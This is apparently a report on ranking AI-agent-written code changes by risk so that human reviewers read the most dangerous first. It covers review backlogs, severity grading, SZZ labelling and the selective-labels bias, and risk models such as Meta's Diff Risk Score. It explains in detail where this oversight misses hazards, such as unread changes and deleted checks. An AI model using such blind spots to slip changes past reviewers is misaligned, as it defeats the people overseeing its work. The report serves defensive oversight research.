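# Ranking AI-written code changes by risk for human safety review

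## Why AI-written changes need an order of review

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed edit before it becomes part of a program. This depends on a rough balance between how fast people write code and how fast others can read it. AI coding agents, language models that can plan an edit, write it, run the tests and submit the result, have upset that balance. When more edits arrive than people can read closely, someone has to decide which ones a person reads first. One way is to estimate how likely each edit is to do harm, and how much, and start with the riskiest.

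### From proposal to landing

A codebase is the shared collection of files from which engineers build software. An engineer who wants to alter it submits an edit as one unit, called a change. Engineers call this unit a pull request on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, and a diff at Meta. Others call it a patch.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual review process. The author of a change, or a tool, picks one or more reviewers, who read the altered lines and leave comments. The author answers and revises until the reviewers accept the change or somebody closes it. Reviewers have always looked for clumsy design as well as danger, and they also use review to learn what their colleagues are doing. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the other steps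 at that company. The author attaches a description and a test plan, automated tests run, and an accepted change merges into the shared codebase, which is called landing. The change then goes out to users in stages while engineers watch the logs, ready to undo it. Landing matters most for safety because many of the defences after it detect harm that has already begun.

An agent can do nearly all of this in the author's place. Meta's RACER, for instance, picks up a task such as deleting unused code, writes the change in an isolated environment, runs checks, submits the result and revises it when a reviewer comments. Adams and colleagues report that about 3,000 of its changes land each week, 59% of them with no human revisions. In this report, a change's generator is the agent or model that wrote it.

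Coding agents increase the number of changes to review, but the steps for reviewing each one stay the same. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, gathered 456,535 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub by June 2025. One developer in their data submitted 164 agent-written changes in three days, compared with 176 of their own in the previous three years. A human author also normally understands a change before anyone else sees it, whereas the reviewer of an agent's change may be the first person to try to understand it. Developers complained to Newman and colleagues about authors who pass on generated code without taking responsibility for it.

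### How far review has fallen behind

Adams and colleagues report that at Meta, lines of code per human-landed change rose 105.9% in a year and changes per developer per month rose 51%. Agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase in changes per developer. If the two averages cover the same changes, code per developer roughly tripled (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though Adams and colleagues don't say by how much, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

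*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how such growth affects reviewers. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in merged changes per engineer per month. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using the tools in different months, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after first use, then subtracted the change in output over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed (a staggered difference-in-differences design). This removes the effect of anything that affected everyone at once. But because the tools were not assigned at random, it cannot separate their effect from that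 of a developer's own decision to work differently from the month they started using them.

Monthly changes per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase, a factor of about 1.46 in their preferred model, to AI use. The cause hardly matters to reviewers, who have to handle all the changes. The company's total volume of changes grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer's load about doubled.

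The company coped mainly by having people read less of the code. The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. People also commented on a smaller share of the changes they did review. Changes with at least one human comment fell from about 39% of the total to about 21%, while those that people approved without comment stayed at around half.

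Delays grew too. After the mandate, changes that carried the company's AI label took about 20% longer from first human review to merging or closing than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. Across the company, the 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge rose to about 66 hours during 2025, then fell in early 2026 because more changes were bypassing careful review. For changes that drew a written human comment, the same measure peaked near 114 hours and then stayed around 73, still above the 63 or so from before the surge.

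Reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) did not rise as a share of all changes, and authors did not open a disproportionate number of bug fixes after AI-labelled work. This is decent evidence against a sudden surge in ordinary bugs. He and colleagues concede that both measures miss incidents and slower damage. The measures are even weaker at detecting rare, severe harm, because a handful of dangerous changes a month would barely move the revert rate. The data also come from one AI-friendly company with uncapped tool budgets, so its growth in output is probably nearer an upper bound than an average.

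A broader study also found longer delays. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard compared software firms before and after they adopted coding tools, using work records from more than 700 firms up to March 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*. After firms began using agents, pull requests rose 23% and the average time to review and merge one rose 49%, from 7.03 days to 10.48, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Chen and Stratton found no statistically significant rise in completed software.

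Outsiders can measure AI authorship and human review in open-source projects. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no agent-written changes, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. By the end of the later period, at least 17% of changes showed traces of AI authorship, and the true share could be higher because many tools leave no trace. They counted a merged change as reviewed if a person other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

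The share of changes that people reviewed held at roughly 80% for changes without signs of AI. For AI changes, it ran a median of 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap vanishes when the researchers weight repositories by active contributors instead of volume of changes, so a few busy repositories may well account for it. The lower rates were among 42 accounts that merged 300 or more changes in some quarter, which Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and under 30% at the low point in 2026. The decline was milder, to a quarterly median of 40%, in repositories that stayed active throughout. The researchers defined fleet operators by volume alone, and nobody checked how much of their code AI wrote. They also found that the AI label did not make a change less likely to get a human review. High volume seems to reduce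 human review more than AI authorship does, though there may be other causes.

Reviewers also leave fewer comments per line than they used to. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early-2024 rate for changes without signs of AI, and to 36% for AI changes. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests reduced attention. Some of the decline may have other causes, since changes have grown longer, generated code can be wordy, and automated reviewers now catch small faults that people used to point out.

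Many organisations already use AI to review AI-written code, but they still have to choose which changes a human reads. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools. In it, 47% said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and found no link between using AI review and having less trouble keeping up. This correlational result doesn't show that the tools are ineffective, because the teams having the most trouble may be the ones that adopt them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about a third of changes received no human review, and some rule or habit determined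 which ones.

### Four uses of a risk estimate

A risk score is a number assigned to each change that should rise with either the change's probability of harm or its expected harm (probability multiplied by severity). The ranker is the rule, model or procedure that puts changes in order for review. Meta's Diff Risk Score, for example, is a machine-learning model that predicts how likely a change is to cause a negative outcome, chiefly a production incident (a failure in the live service). It began as a way to let low-risk changes land during code freezes, when ordinary landing stops, and Adams and colleagues count about 20 features that now use it. These features use the score for different purposes, and it can work well for one but fail for another.

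Ordering a review queue is the least demanding use of a risk score, because only the relative order of the scores matters. The scores determine which change a reviewer opens first, and doubling all of them would leave the queue unchanged.

Gating compares a change's risk score with a cut-off to decide whether the change may land. Meta's RADAR uses scores this way to land some low-risk changes without human review. With a fixed cut-off, doubling every score would hold back changes that had previously passed, so each score has to correspond to a definite level of risk.

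A risk score can also help in choosing a reviewer, and Meta uses its score to recommend reviewers for high-risk changes. But a score alone is a weak basis for this choice, because two changes with the same score may need different reviewers, such as a security engineer for an edit to a login system and someone else for an edit to a billing system.

Reviewers need more detailed information than a score for the whole change to know which lines to worry about in a 400-line change. At Meta, a separate language-model reviewer writes the line-by-line comments.

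In practice, ordering becomes gating as soon as reviewers run short of time. If they stop at the hundredth change and the rest are merged without review, the hundredth place is a cut-off, even if nobody chose it.

### A thousand changes and time for a hundred

Suppose agents at one company submit 1,000 changes a week and 20 of them are hazardous, meaning that each would cause or enable harm above some stated severity if it landed as written. The reviewers have time to read 100 of the changes, which is their review budget. The base rate, the share of all changes that are hazardous, is 2%.

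If the reviewers pick at random, each hazardous change has a one-in-ten chance of being among the 100, so they reach 2 of the 20 on average. In about one week in eight, they reach none.

Suppose a ranker puts 12 of the 20 hazardous changes in the first 100 places. Recall at budget is the share of hazardous changes that people review, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Precision at budget is the share of reviewed changes that are hazardous, here 12 of 100, or 12%. The other 8 hazardous changes are among the 900 that nobody reviews. Adams and colleagues illustrate the aim of the Diff Risk Score with the same proportions, flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents.

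A precision of 12% sounds poor, since 88 of the 100 changes turn out to be harmless. But only 20 hazardous changes exist, so even a perfect ranking could not exceed 20%. The quantities are tied together:

precision at budget = recall at budget × base rate ÷ share of changes reviewed

In the example, precision is 0.60 × 0.02 ÷ 0.10 = 0.12, or 12%. If the base rate were 2 in 1,000 and recall stayed at 60%, precision would drop to 1.2%, or one hazardous change for every 83 that a reviewer reads. Reviewers at two companies could therefore find hazardous changes at very different rates even if their rankers had the same recall.

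The example makes at least two simplifying assumptions: that a hazardous change is caught once a person reads it, and that every change takes equally long to read. It still shows how growth in volume affects review. If the agents submit 2,000 changes a week at the same base rate, 40 are hazardous. Reviewers still have time for only 100 changes, so random picking still reaches 2 hazardous ones, and its recall halves from 10% to 5%. Reviewers with a ranker now read only the top 5% of the list. If 9 of the 12 hazardous changes they caught before were in the first 50 places, and the ranker sorts the longer list equally well, they now catch 18 of the 40. Precision rises from 12% to 18%, so the reviewers might feel that the ranker had improved, but recall falls from 60% to 45%, and the number of hazardous changes that nobody reads rises from 8 to 22.

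## Defining a hazardous change and labelling past ones

A count such as 20 hazardous changes in 1,000 means little without a written definition of a hazardous change. The definition determines which past changes a ranker learns from and which ones count as misses when people check its work. A usable definition lists the harms and sets a minimum severity, because "anything that might break production" is too loose for either purpose. It also specifies which version of a change people should judge. For safety review, that is the version the generator submitted, before any reviewer improved it.

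### Four kinds of harm

Most research on risky changes is about bugs, which are an imperfect substitute for hazards. Many bugs are too minor to need a safety review, and some dangerous changes work exactly as intended. *An Industrial Study on the Risk of Software Changes* (Shihab, Hassan and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an edit that makes an application save the user's work every minute instead of every 30 seconds. The paper counts this edit as risky whether or not it contains a bug, because it could affect many users.

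Safety reviewers look mostly for four kinds of harm. Injury and physical damage come from software that controls physical processes such as steering, heating, dosing or switching. Security and privacy breaches let people read, alter or take what they shouldn't. Loss of service ranges from a slow web page to an ambulance dispatcher's blank screen. The fourth kind, weakened safeguards, is the easiest to overlook because a change that deletes a log entry, widens a permission, removes a test or silences an alarm causes no immediate harm. But it removes something that would have stopped or revealed a later fault, so the definition has to cover changes that enable harm as well as those that cause it.

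A change's topic is a poor guide to whether it is hazardous. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, searched the titles and descriptions of 33,596 agent-written pull requests for security terms, checked the results by hand and confirmed 1,293 as security-related, about 4%. In most of these, the agents strengthened the software with tests, documentation, safer settings or better error handling. A ranker that treated all 1,293 as hazardous would send reviewers many edits that make programs safer. A keyword search would also miss a dangerous edit described as a cleanup.

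### Grading severity

Safety engineers grade the severity of a failure separately from its likelihood. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, they assume a function has failed in a particular driving situation and then rate three things. Severity ranges from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure is how often a car is in that situation, from E0 to E4 (more than 10% of its operating time). Controllability is how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm, from C0 to C3 (fewer than 90% of them could).

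A table in the standard converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A up to D, or into QM, meaning ordinary quality management is enough. If no rating is zero, adding the three ratings gives the same result: 10 is D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM.

Suppose an agent edits one line in a car's lighting controller and reverses a condition by mistake, so that both headlamps go out when the automatic mode takes over after dark. On an unlit road at speed this could kill someone, so severity is S3. If cars spend between 1% and 10% of their operating time on such roads at night, exposure is E3. Perhaps 95% of drivers would manage to brake in their lane or switch the lamps back on, so controllability is C2. The three ratings add up to 8, which corresponds to ASIL B. If the error turned off only one headlamp, nearly every driver would cope, so controllability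 would be C1 and the level would fall to ASIL A. These ratings are judgments, and another engineer could reasonably defend E4.

ISO 26262 grades failures of vehicle functions, so applying it to a code change requires first working out which function the change could make fail. Its levels are also only a ranking, so someone must assign a number to a level such as B before multiplying it by a probability.

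IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, has a coarser scale. Class C software could contribute to death or serious injury, class B to a lesser injury, and class A to no injury. Engineers assign the class by assuming the software will fail, then allowing for protections outside it, such as a valve that limits flow. A team can quickly give each change a first grade by using the class of the code it touches. That grade is an upper limit, because even class C code can have harmless changes, such as a spelling correction in a comment.

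Neither standard has a grade for leaked patient records or a deleted test. A team has to write those parts of the definition itself, and pairs of examples on either side of the line are more use to the people applying it than adjectives such as "serious". A company that makes hospital software might write:

| Harm | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Injury or physical damage | A pump's screen shows the dose in the wrong typeface | The pump accepts ten times the maximum dose |
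| Security or privacy breach | An error message reveals a version number | Any logged-in user can open any patient's file |
| Loss of service | A monthly report loads slowly | Emergency staff can't open files for ten minutes |
| Weakened safeguards | The agent deletes a duplicate test | The agent switches off the alarm for repeated failed logins |

These scales do not take the length of an edit into account. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of artificial code histories for testing tools, includes a fix that adds a single exclamation mark, turning `return locked` into `return !locked`. The mark means "not", so before the fix the program returned the opposite of the lock's actual state. If the lock protects a door or a user account, that error matters far more than a mistake in 1,000 lines of reformatted documentation. Longer edits offer more places for a mistake,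 and Shihab and colleagues found that the number of lines added was among the best predictors of which changes developers called risky. But length affects only the probability of a fault, not its severity, which depends on what the code controls.

### Labels from ordinary records

Once a team has defined a hazardous change, it needs labels for past changes, meaning recorded judgments or outcomes that show whether each was hazardous. Most companies already have several sources of labels, nearly all of them by-products of other work.

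Production incidents are the most convincing evidence that a past change was hazardous, because something went wrong and someone usually graded how badly. Incident records cover loss of service well, since customers complain within minutes. They cover unnoticed data theft poorly and weakened safeguards even worse, because a change that silences an alarm also makes its own damage less likely to be recorded.

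Reverts are easy to count because the version-control system records them. But engineers also revert harmless changes, such as when two edits conflict or a launch slips, and they may fix a serious fault with a new edit instead of a revert.

Reviewers' comments are useful for labelling because they come before any harm. A comment that an edit skips the permission check is strong evidence about that edit. Changes without comments are harder to label. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all changes without a comment, and in such cases the reviewer may have found no problems or may have only skimmed the change.

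Vulnerabilities found later often have careful severity ratings, but they are found only where somebody looked. Siddiq and colleagues point out that errors in security-related code can pass tests and automated analysis and weaken a system without any visible failure.

In expert annotation, an engineer reads an old change and grades it. This is the only one of these sources that doesn't depend on a change having caused an accident or caught an earlier reviewer's attention. It can cover all four harms, but it is slow because nearly all the changes an expert reads will turn out to be harmless.

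### Tracing a fix back to its cause

Bug reports and vulnerability records usually lead to the change that repaired a fault, while a ranker needs to learn from the change that introduced it. The standard way to get from one to the other is SZZ, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It has four steps:

1. Find the fixes, by matching changes to entries in the bug tracker. A bug number in the change's description is the usual clue.
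2. For each fix, list the lines it deleted or altered.
3. For each of those lines, look up the earlier change that last touched it. In Git, the most common version-control system, the command for this is `git blame`.
4. Discard changes that can't be responsible, chiefly those that landed after someone had reported the bug. Label the rest as bug-introducing.

Suppose change A sets an infusion pump's dose limit to 100 instead of 10, and months later change B renames the variable on the same line. When a fix corrects the number, `git blame` returns B, so SZZ labels the harmless change B as hazardous and misses A. Later versions of SZZ try to skip edits that only reformat or reorganise code, with mixed success.

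SZZ's errors begin at its first step, identifying bug fixes. *Issues with SZZ* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2019) examined 38 Apache open-source projects and found that only about half of the changes SZZ identified as bug fixes were correct, and that it missed about a fifth of the real ones. Much of the error came from people filing improvements and other requests as bugs. For every correctly filed bug, 0.74 other issues were wrongly filed as bugs.

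The best evidence on how well SZZ traces bugs to the changes that caused them comes from Linux, whose developers have routinely named the responsible change when submitting a fix since 2013. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) tested six versions of SZZ on 76,046 such fixes. Precision, the share of changes SZZ identified that had in fact caused the bug, ranged from 0.40 to 0.59. Recall, the share of bug-causing changes that SZZ found, ranged from 0.43 to 0.58. Three annotators checked a sample of 383 of the developers' answers and judged that only about four in five clearly pointed to the cause.

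SZZ also misses many bug-introducing changes outside Linux. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) had earlier collected a smaller set of fixes from many projects, whose developers named the change that introduced the bug. The same six versions of SZZ had recall between 0.45 and 0.69 on that set. Both tests started from known fixes, so they don't measure errors in SZZ's first step, identifying the fixes. If half the supposed fixes are real and half the changes blamed for them did introduce the bug, about a quarter of SZZ's labels are right. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different projects and assumes that the errors are independent.

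For safety work, SZZ's worst gap is bugs caused by missing code. Developers usually fix a missing permission check or dose limit by adding lines, and SZZ has nothing to trace when a fix only adds lines. In the Linux data, 17.47% of fixes removed no lines. Higo and colleagues ran four SZZ tools in nine configurations on 17 scenarios about omitted or deleted code, and no configuration passed any of them. In the 14 scenarios where the fix only added code, no configuration flagged any commit as the cause. The scenarios are artificial, so they can't show how often this happens in practice, but the Linux figure suggests that it is common.

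A change that only deletes code, such as one that removes a check, is just as hard to trace, because it leaves no line to blame. Lyu and colleagues found that such changes made up 0.7% of those that Linux developers named as the cause of a bug. These changes may rarely do harm, or deleting a log or a test may rarely lead to a bug report.

Language models have improved the tracing of bugs to the changes that introduced them. *AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a model five tools for searching a project's history and lets it investigate each fix for up to 15 turns. On 1,500 Linux fixes, it reached a precision of 0.788 and a recall of 0.711, compared with 0.452 and 0.578 for basic SZZ. Recall was only 0.452 on Apache projects, where a bug more often comes from several changes and the agent tends to identify only one. The tool's developers ran these tests themselves, but the correct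 answers came from outside their team.

Herbold and colleagues found that labelling errors in the training data made no significant difference to bug-prediction models, while errors in the test data could significantly alter the results of an evaluation. But according to *SZZ in the time of Pull Requests* (2022), Fan and colleagues found that training on labels from one version of SZZ significantly reduced prediction accuracy because of its mistakes, while the mistakes of two other versions had little effect. Scarce expert time is probably best spent on the changes used for testing.

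Neither result can be assumed to hold for rare hazards. Among the thousand weekly changes, wrongly labelling 2% of the 980 harmless ones would add about 20 false hazards, as many as there are real ones. SZZ only finds the sources of bugs, so someone still has to grade each bug's severity to identify which changes were hazardous.

### Late labels, near misses and disagreement

Some hazardous changes are not discovered for years. Lyu and colleagues describe a fault in a Linux storage driver caused by a rewrite of a different file four years before the fix. A recent change with no known harm may therefore still be hazardous, and a ranker trained to treat it as safe may be learning from a wrong label. Suppose 10 of each week's 20 hazardous changes are discovered within six months and the other 10 later. In six-month-old data, half of the hazardous changes still look safe, and in last week's data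 nearly all of them do. A newly adopted coding agent will look safer than its predecessor for the same reason. Teams can reduce the problem by waiting the same length of time before labelling each change and marking younger changes as unknown.

Near misses also go unrecorded, because the hazard is fixed before the change merges. Suppose a reviewer notices a missing permission check and the agent adds it before merging. The outcome records show one uneventful change, although the first version submitted was hazardous by definition. That version is a useful example for a ranker, but only if the team stored it along with the reviewer's finding. Because of this problem, Shihab and colleagues did not use later bugs to judge whether developers had been right to mark changes as risky. The marked changes got extra scrutiny, and some may have been revised before they merged.

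Other near misses are merged and do no damage only by luck, such as a setting that exposes a database for a weekend when nobody happens to look. It makes sense to grade such a change by the harm it could plausibly have done, although people disagree about what is plausible.

A study by Shihab and colleagues shows that developers can apply the same definition of a risky change differently. For a year, more than 450 developers in over 60 teams could mark each change they submitted as risky or not, where a risky change was one needing extra attention such as careful review or more testing. They labelled over 7,000 changes. Teams working on applications tended to mark only large changes as risky, while the user-interface team marked changes of any size that might affect other parts of the code. A model that used facts such as a change's size and the history of its files identified 59.4% of the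 changes marked risky. Adding the developer's name raised this to 77.5% and reduced false alarms. Part of that gain may come from real differences in the developers' work rather than in how they applied the definition. The study can't separate the two because each change was labelled only by its author.

The developers' judgments were still useful, since only 3.1% of the changes they marked as not risky introduced a bug. Of those misjudged changes, 70.8% had other changes linked to them, compared with 7.4% of the correctly judged ones, so people seem to have trouble spotting risks that arise from several edits together.

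Measuring disagreement properly requires two people to grade the same changes independently, and with rare hazards the obvious measure is misleading. Suppose two experts each label the weekly thousand, each marks 20 changes as hazardous, and they have 10 in common. They agree on 980 of the 1,000 changes, or 98%. Yet each of them rejects half of the other's hazards. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

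kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here chance agreement is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ 0.0392, or about 0.49. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Low agreement often means that the definition is unclear, and discussing the disputed cases is a good way to improve it. When Lyu and colleagues checked the Linux fixes, their annotators first discussed practice examples and wrote guidelines, then labelled separately, then settled their differences. The annotators could also answer "not sure", which kept forced guesses from hiding gaps in their knowledge. They gave that answer for about 7% of the sample because they didn't know the Linux kernel well enough.

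### How unread changes come to look safe

Even accurate labels can mislead when earlier decisions determined which changes were labelled. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this problem in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them, so the records contain no direct evidence of what jailed defendants would have done. Code review has the same problem because reviewers find hazards in the changes they read, and the ranking determined which changes they read.

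Suppose the 1,000 weekly changes include 100 to payment code and 100 to deployment settings, the files that control how the program runs once released. Each of these groups contains 8 hazardous changes, so they are equally dangerous. The other 800 changes contain 4. The original ranker puts 60 payment changes and 40 settings changes in the top 100. Reviewers find 7 hazards among those payment changes and 5 among the settings changes, for a total of 12 out of 20, as before.

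The team then retrains the ranker on what the reviewers found, counting every unread change as safe. The new ranker orders areas by their recorded hazard rate and keeps the old order within each area. For simplicity, we assume that no unread hazard causes a noticeable incident in the meantime.

| Ranker | Payment changes read | Settings changes read | Hazards found | Recorded hazard rate, payments | Recorded hazard rate, settings |
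|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 40 | 7 + 5 = 12 | 7% | 5% |
| After first retraining | 100 | 0 | 8 + 0 = 8 | 8% | 0% |
| After second retraining | 100 | 0 | 8 + 0 = 8 | 8% | 0% |

After the first retraining, payment changes rank above settings changes because their recorded hazard rate is 7%, compared with 5% for settings changes, so they fill the whole review budget. Reviewers find one more hazard in the extra payment changes but miss five in the settings changes they no longer review. True recall falls from 60% to 40%, but measured recall stays at 100% because the records contain only the hazards that reviewers found.

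The second retraining removes the evidence that deployment settings are dangerous, but the loss is easy to miss because reviewers find the same 8 hazards as before. If the company had hired more reviewers after the first retraining and raised the budget to 150 readings, reviewers would have spent the extra 50 on settings, the next area in line, and found at least 5 hazards. After the second retraining, settings score zero like everything else, so reviewers would spread the extra 50 readings over 900 changes and find fewer than one hazard on average (50 × 12 ÷ 900 ≈ 0.7).

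In practice some unread hazards do cause incidents. Those incidents would eventually raise the score for settings again, but only after they had done harm. Training on incidents alone produces the opposite error. The original ranker let through one hazardous payment change and three hazardous settings changes. If all four caused incidents, settings would look three times as dangerous as payments simply because reviewers had caught more of the payment hazards before they landed.

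Statistical corrections offer limited help. The usual approach gives extra weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones, but *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that such methods often fail here, even when the data include everything that influenced the decisions. One reason is that if a ranked queue never sends a settings change to a reviewer, there are no labelled settings changes to give extra weight to. Lakkaraju and colleagues compare algorithms with human judges by using differences in leniency between judges, which mean that outcomes exist for defendants whom a stricter judge would have jailed. A single ranker with a single cut-off provides no such variation. The difficulty is general because, as D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the data for judging a new system come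 from the decisions that the system is supposed to improve.

The simplest precaution is to label changes that nobody examined differently from those that somebody examined and found safe. Each label should also include its source, so that hazards found in review can be distinguished from those found through incidents. These labels don't reveal what the unexamined changes contain, so people also have to read an audit sample of them, chosen at random regardless of score.

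## Estimating the risk of a change

The simplest way to estimate a change's risk is to have engineers list the parts of the codebase where a mistake would be dangerous, then have a program flag every change that touches them. This requires no labels from past changes. Statistical models replace the list with patterns learned from past changes, and language models also use the text of the code. Each step has improved accuracy in at least one published test, but the tests differ so much that their results are hard to compare.

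### Rules on paths and permissions

A path rule flags every change to files in a given location in the codebase, such as `payments/refunds`. A permission rule flags changes that alter what a person or program may do, such as giving a reporting tool write access to customer records. Other rules flag changes that contain particular words. Adams and colleagues write that at Meta, a human-written change can't take RADAR's automated route if it contains a forbidden code phrase or touches code subject to financial-reporting law.

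Rules are easy to check, and they can cover a harm that has never happened. If nobody has switched off the alarm for failed logins, a model trained on incidents has no example to learn from, but an engineer can write a rule for changes to the file that controls the alarm.

Path rules treat all changes in one place alike, however much their risk differs. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta once used them for code freezes. Experts chose the paths by judgment and had to keep updating the list, and the rules blocked even edits that only added a comment. In the earlier example, payment code and deployment settings together receive 200 changes a week, 16 of them hazardous. A rule for those two areas flags all 200, twice what reviewers can read, and doesn't rank them. Reviewers who pick 100 of them at random find 8 hazards on average, compared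 with 2 if they pick from all 1,000 changes and 12 if they use the ranker.

More elaborate rules produce a score. ING, a Dutch bank, rates each planned change to its IT systems from 0 to 100, using factors such as the services affected, the complexity of the deployment and past incidents. Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Change*, tested this score on two months of changes and found an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.55, meaning a 55% probability that a randomly chosen harmful change scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Chance would give 50%, so the bank's rules barely distinguished the two.

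### Learning from the features of past changes

Just-in-time defect prediction estimates whether a change will introduce a bug at the moment its author submits it. The classic work is *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* by Kamei and colleagues (2013). The method describes each change with a few numbers, and a statistical model learns which of them go with bugs. Most of the numbers belong to four groups:

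- Size: how many lines the change adds and deletes.
- Spread: how many files and directories it touches, and how evenly it divides its edits among them.
- File history: how many developers have worked on those files, how often and how recently.
- Author experience: how many changes the author has made, both overall and in this part of the code.

The usual measure of how evenly a change is spread across files is entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of changed lines in file i. An edit of 100 lines in one file has an entropy of 0, while an edit of 25 lines in each of four files has an entropy of 2. According to a summary in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Suh and colleagues, 2026), Kamei and colleagues found that size and complexity were the strongest predictors and that author experience added some information.

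Logistic regression is a common way to turn such features into a probability:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of harm, each x is a feature, and each b is a weight that the model learns from labelled changes. Each feature multiplies the odds of harm. Suppose an ordinary change has odds of 1 to 99. An earlier incident in the same file might triple the odds, a link to a critical service might double them, and an author who created the file might halve them. A change with all three features has odds of 3 to 99, or a probability of about 3%.

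Meta's production model in 2024 was a logistic regression. Its builders calculated almost 100 candidate features and kept about a dozen, including the three in this example. Abreu and colleagues point out that such a model has no information about what the new code does. It could flag a harmless comment in a file with a bad history and miss a dangerous line in a file with a clean history.

### Meta's Diff Risk Score

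Abreu and colleagues tried to fill this gap with language models. The best one was iDiffLlama, a model with 13 billion parameters from Meta's Llama family. It produces a score in three steps:

1. Engineers continue training an existing code model on Meta's own code and past changes, so that its training covers edits as well as finished programs.
2. They fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower task. Each example contains a change's title, test plan and code, followed by the label "1" if the change caused a severe incident or "0" if it didn't. The model learns to predict this last token (a unit of text, here a single digit).
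3. A new change has no label yet. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the probability of "1" becomes the risk score.

They decided against simply asking a model to rate a change's risk as a number. A model has no consistent scale of risk, so the same number could mean different things for different changes.

The data came from one organisation within Meta. The researchers trained the models on changes from January 2022 to early May 2023 and tested them on about 181,000 from July to early October 2023, 305 of which caused severe incidents. The table shows the share of those incidents that each model catches if it flags the riskiest 5%, 10% or 50% of changes.

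| Model | 5% flagged | 10% flagged | 50% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| iDiffLlama (13 billion parameters), not fine-tuned, with a separate classifier | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| iCodeLlama (34 billion parameters), fine-tuned | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| iDiffLlama (13 billion parameters), fine-tuned | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

Without fine-tuning, the language model did worse than the regression. The larger iCodeLlama had no initial training on past changes, so that training seems to have mattered more than size. Most of the gain over the regression is near the top of the list, which is the part reviewers would check if they had time for only a few changes.

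Even so, reviewers would have to read a lot of harmless code. When the best model flags 10% of changes, it catches 129 incidents among about 18,100 flagged changes, or one for every 140 (a precision of 0.7%).

The labels are unusually good because experts at Meta trace each severe incident to its trigger instead of relying on a method such as SZZ. But like other incident records, they capture weakened safeguards and unnoticed data theft poorly, so the test can't show how well the score identifies changes that cause these harms.

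The later figure from Adams and colleagues, 60% of incident-causing changes caught by flagging 10% of changes, would be a large improvement on 42.3%. But they give it only as an illustration, with no test set, date or incident count, so 42.3% is the better-supported number. The model has changed since 2024. In an undated post on its engineering site, Meta describes a score that uses a change's code and other information about it, and can highlight risky snippets. The company is building separate models for configuration changes, another large source of its incidents.

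### Other predictors and their data

*DRS-OSS* (Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mockus, 2025) describes an open-source version of Meta's approach. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller public model, on changes from Apache projects and replaced its text output with a single score. The model receives the code and its description, along with the change's size, spread, history and author experience. Because language models handle raw numbers poorly, the researchers converted the numeric features to labels such as "low" or "very high". Training took about two weeks on one graphics processor with 20 GB of memory, which many small teams could afford.

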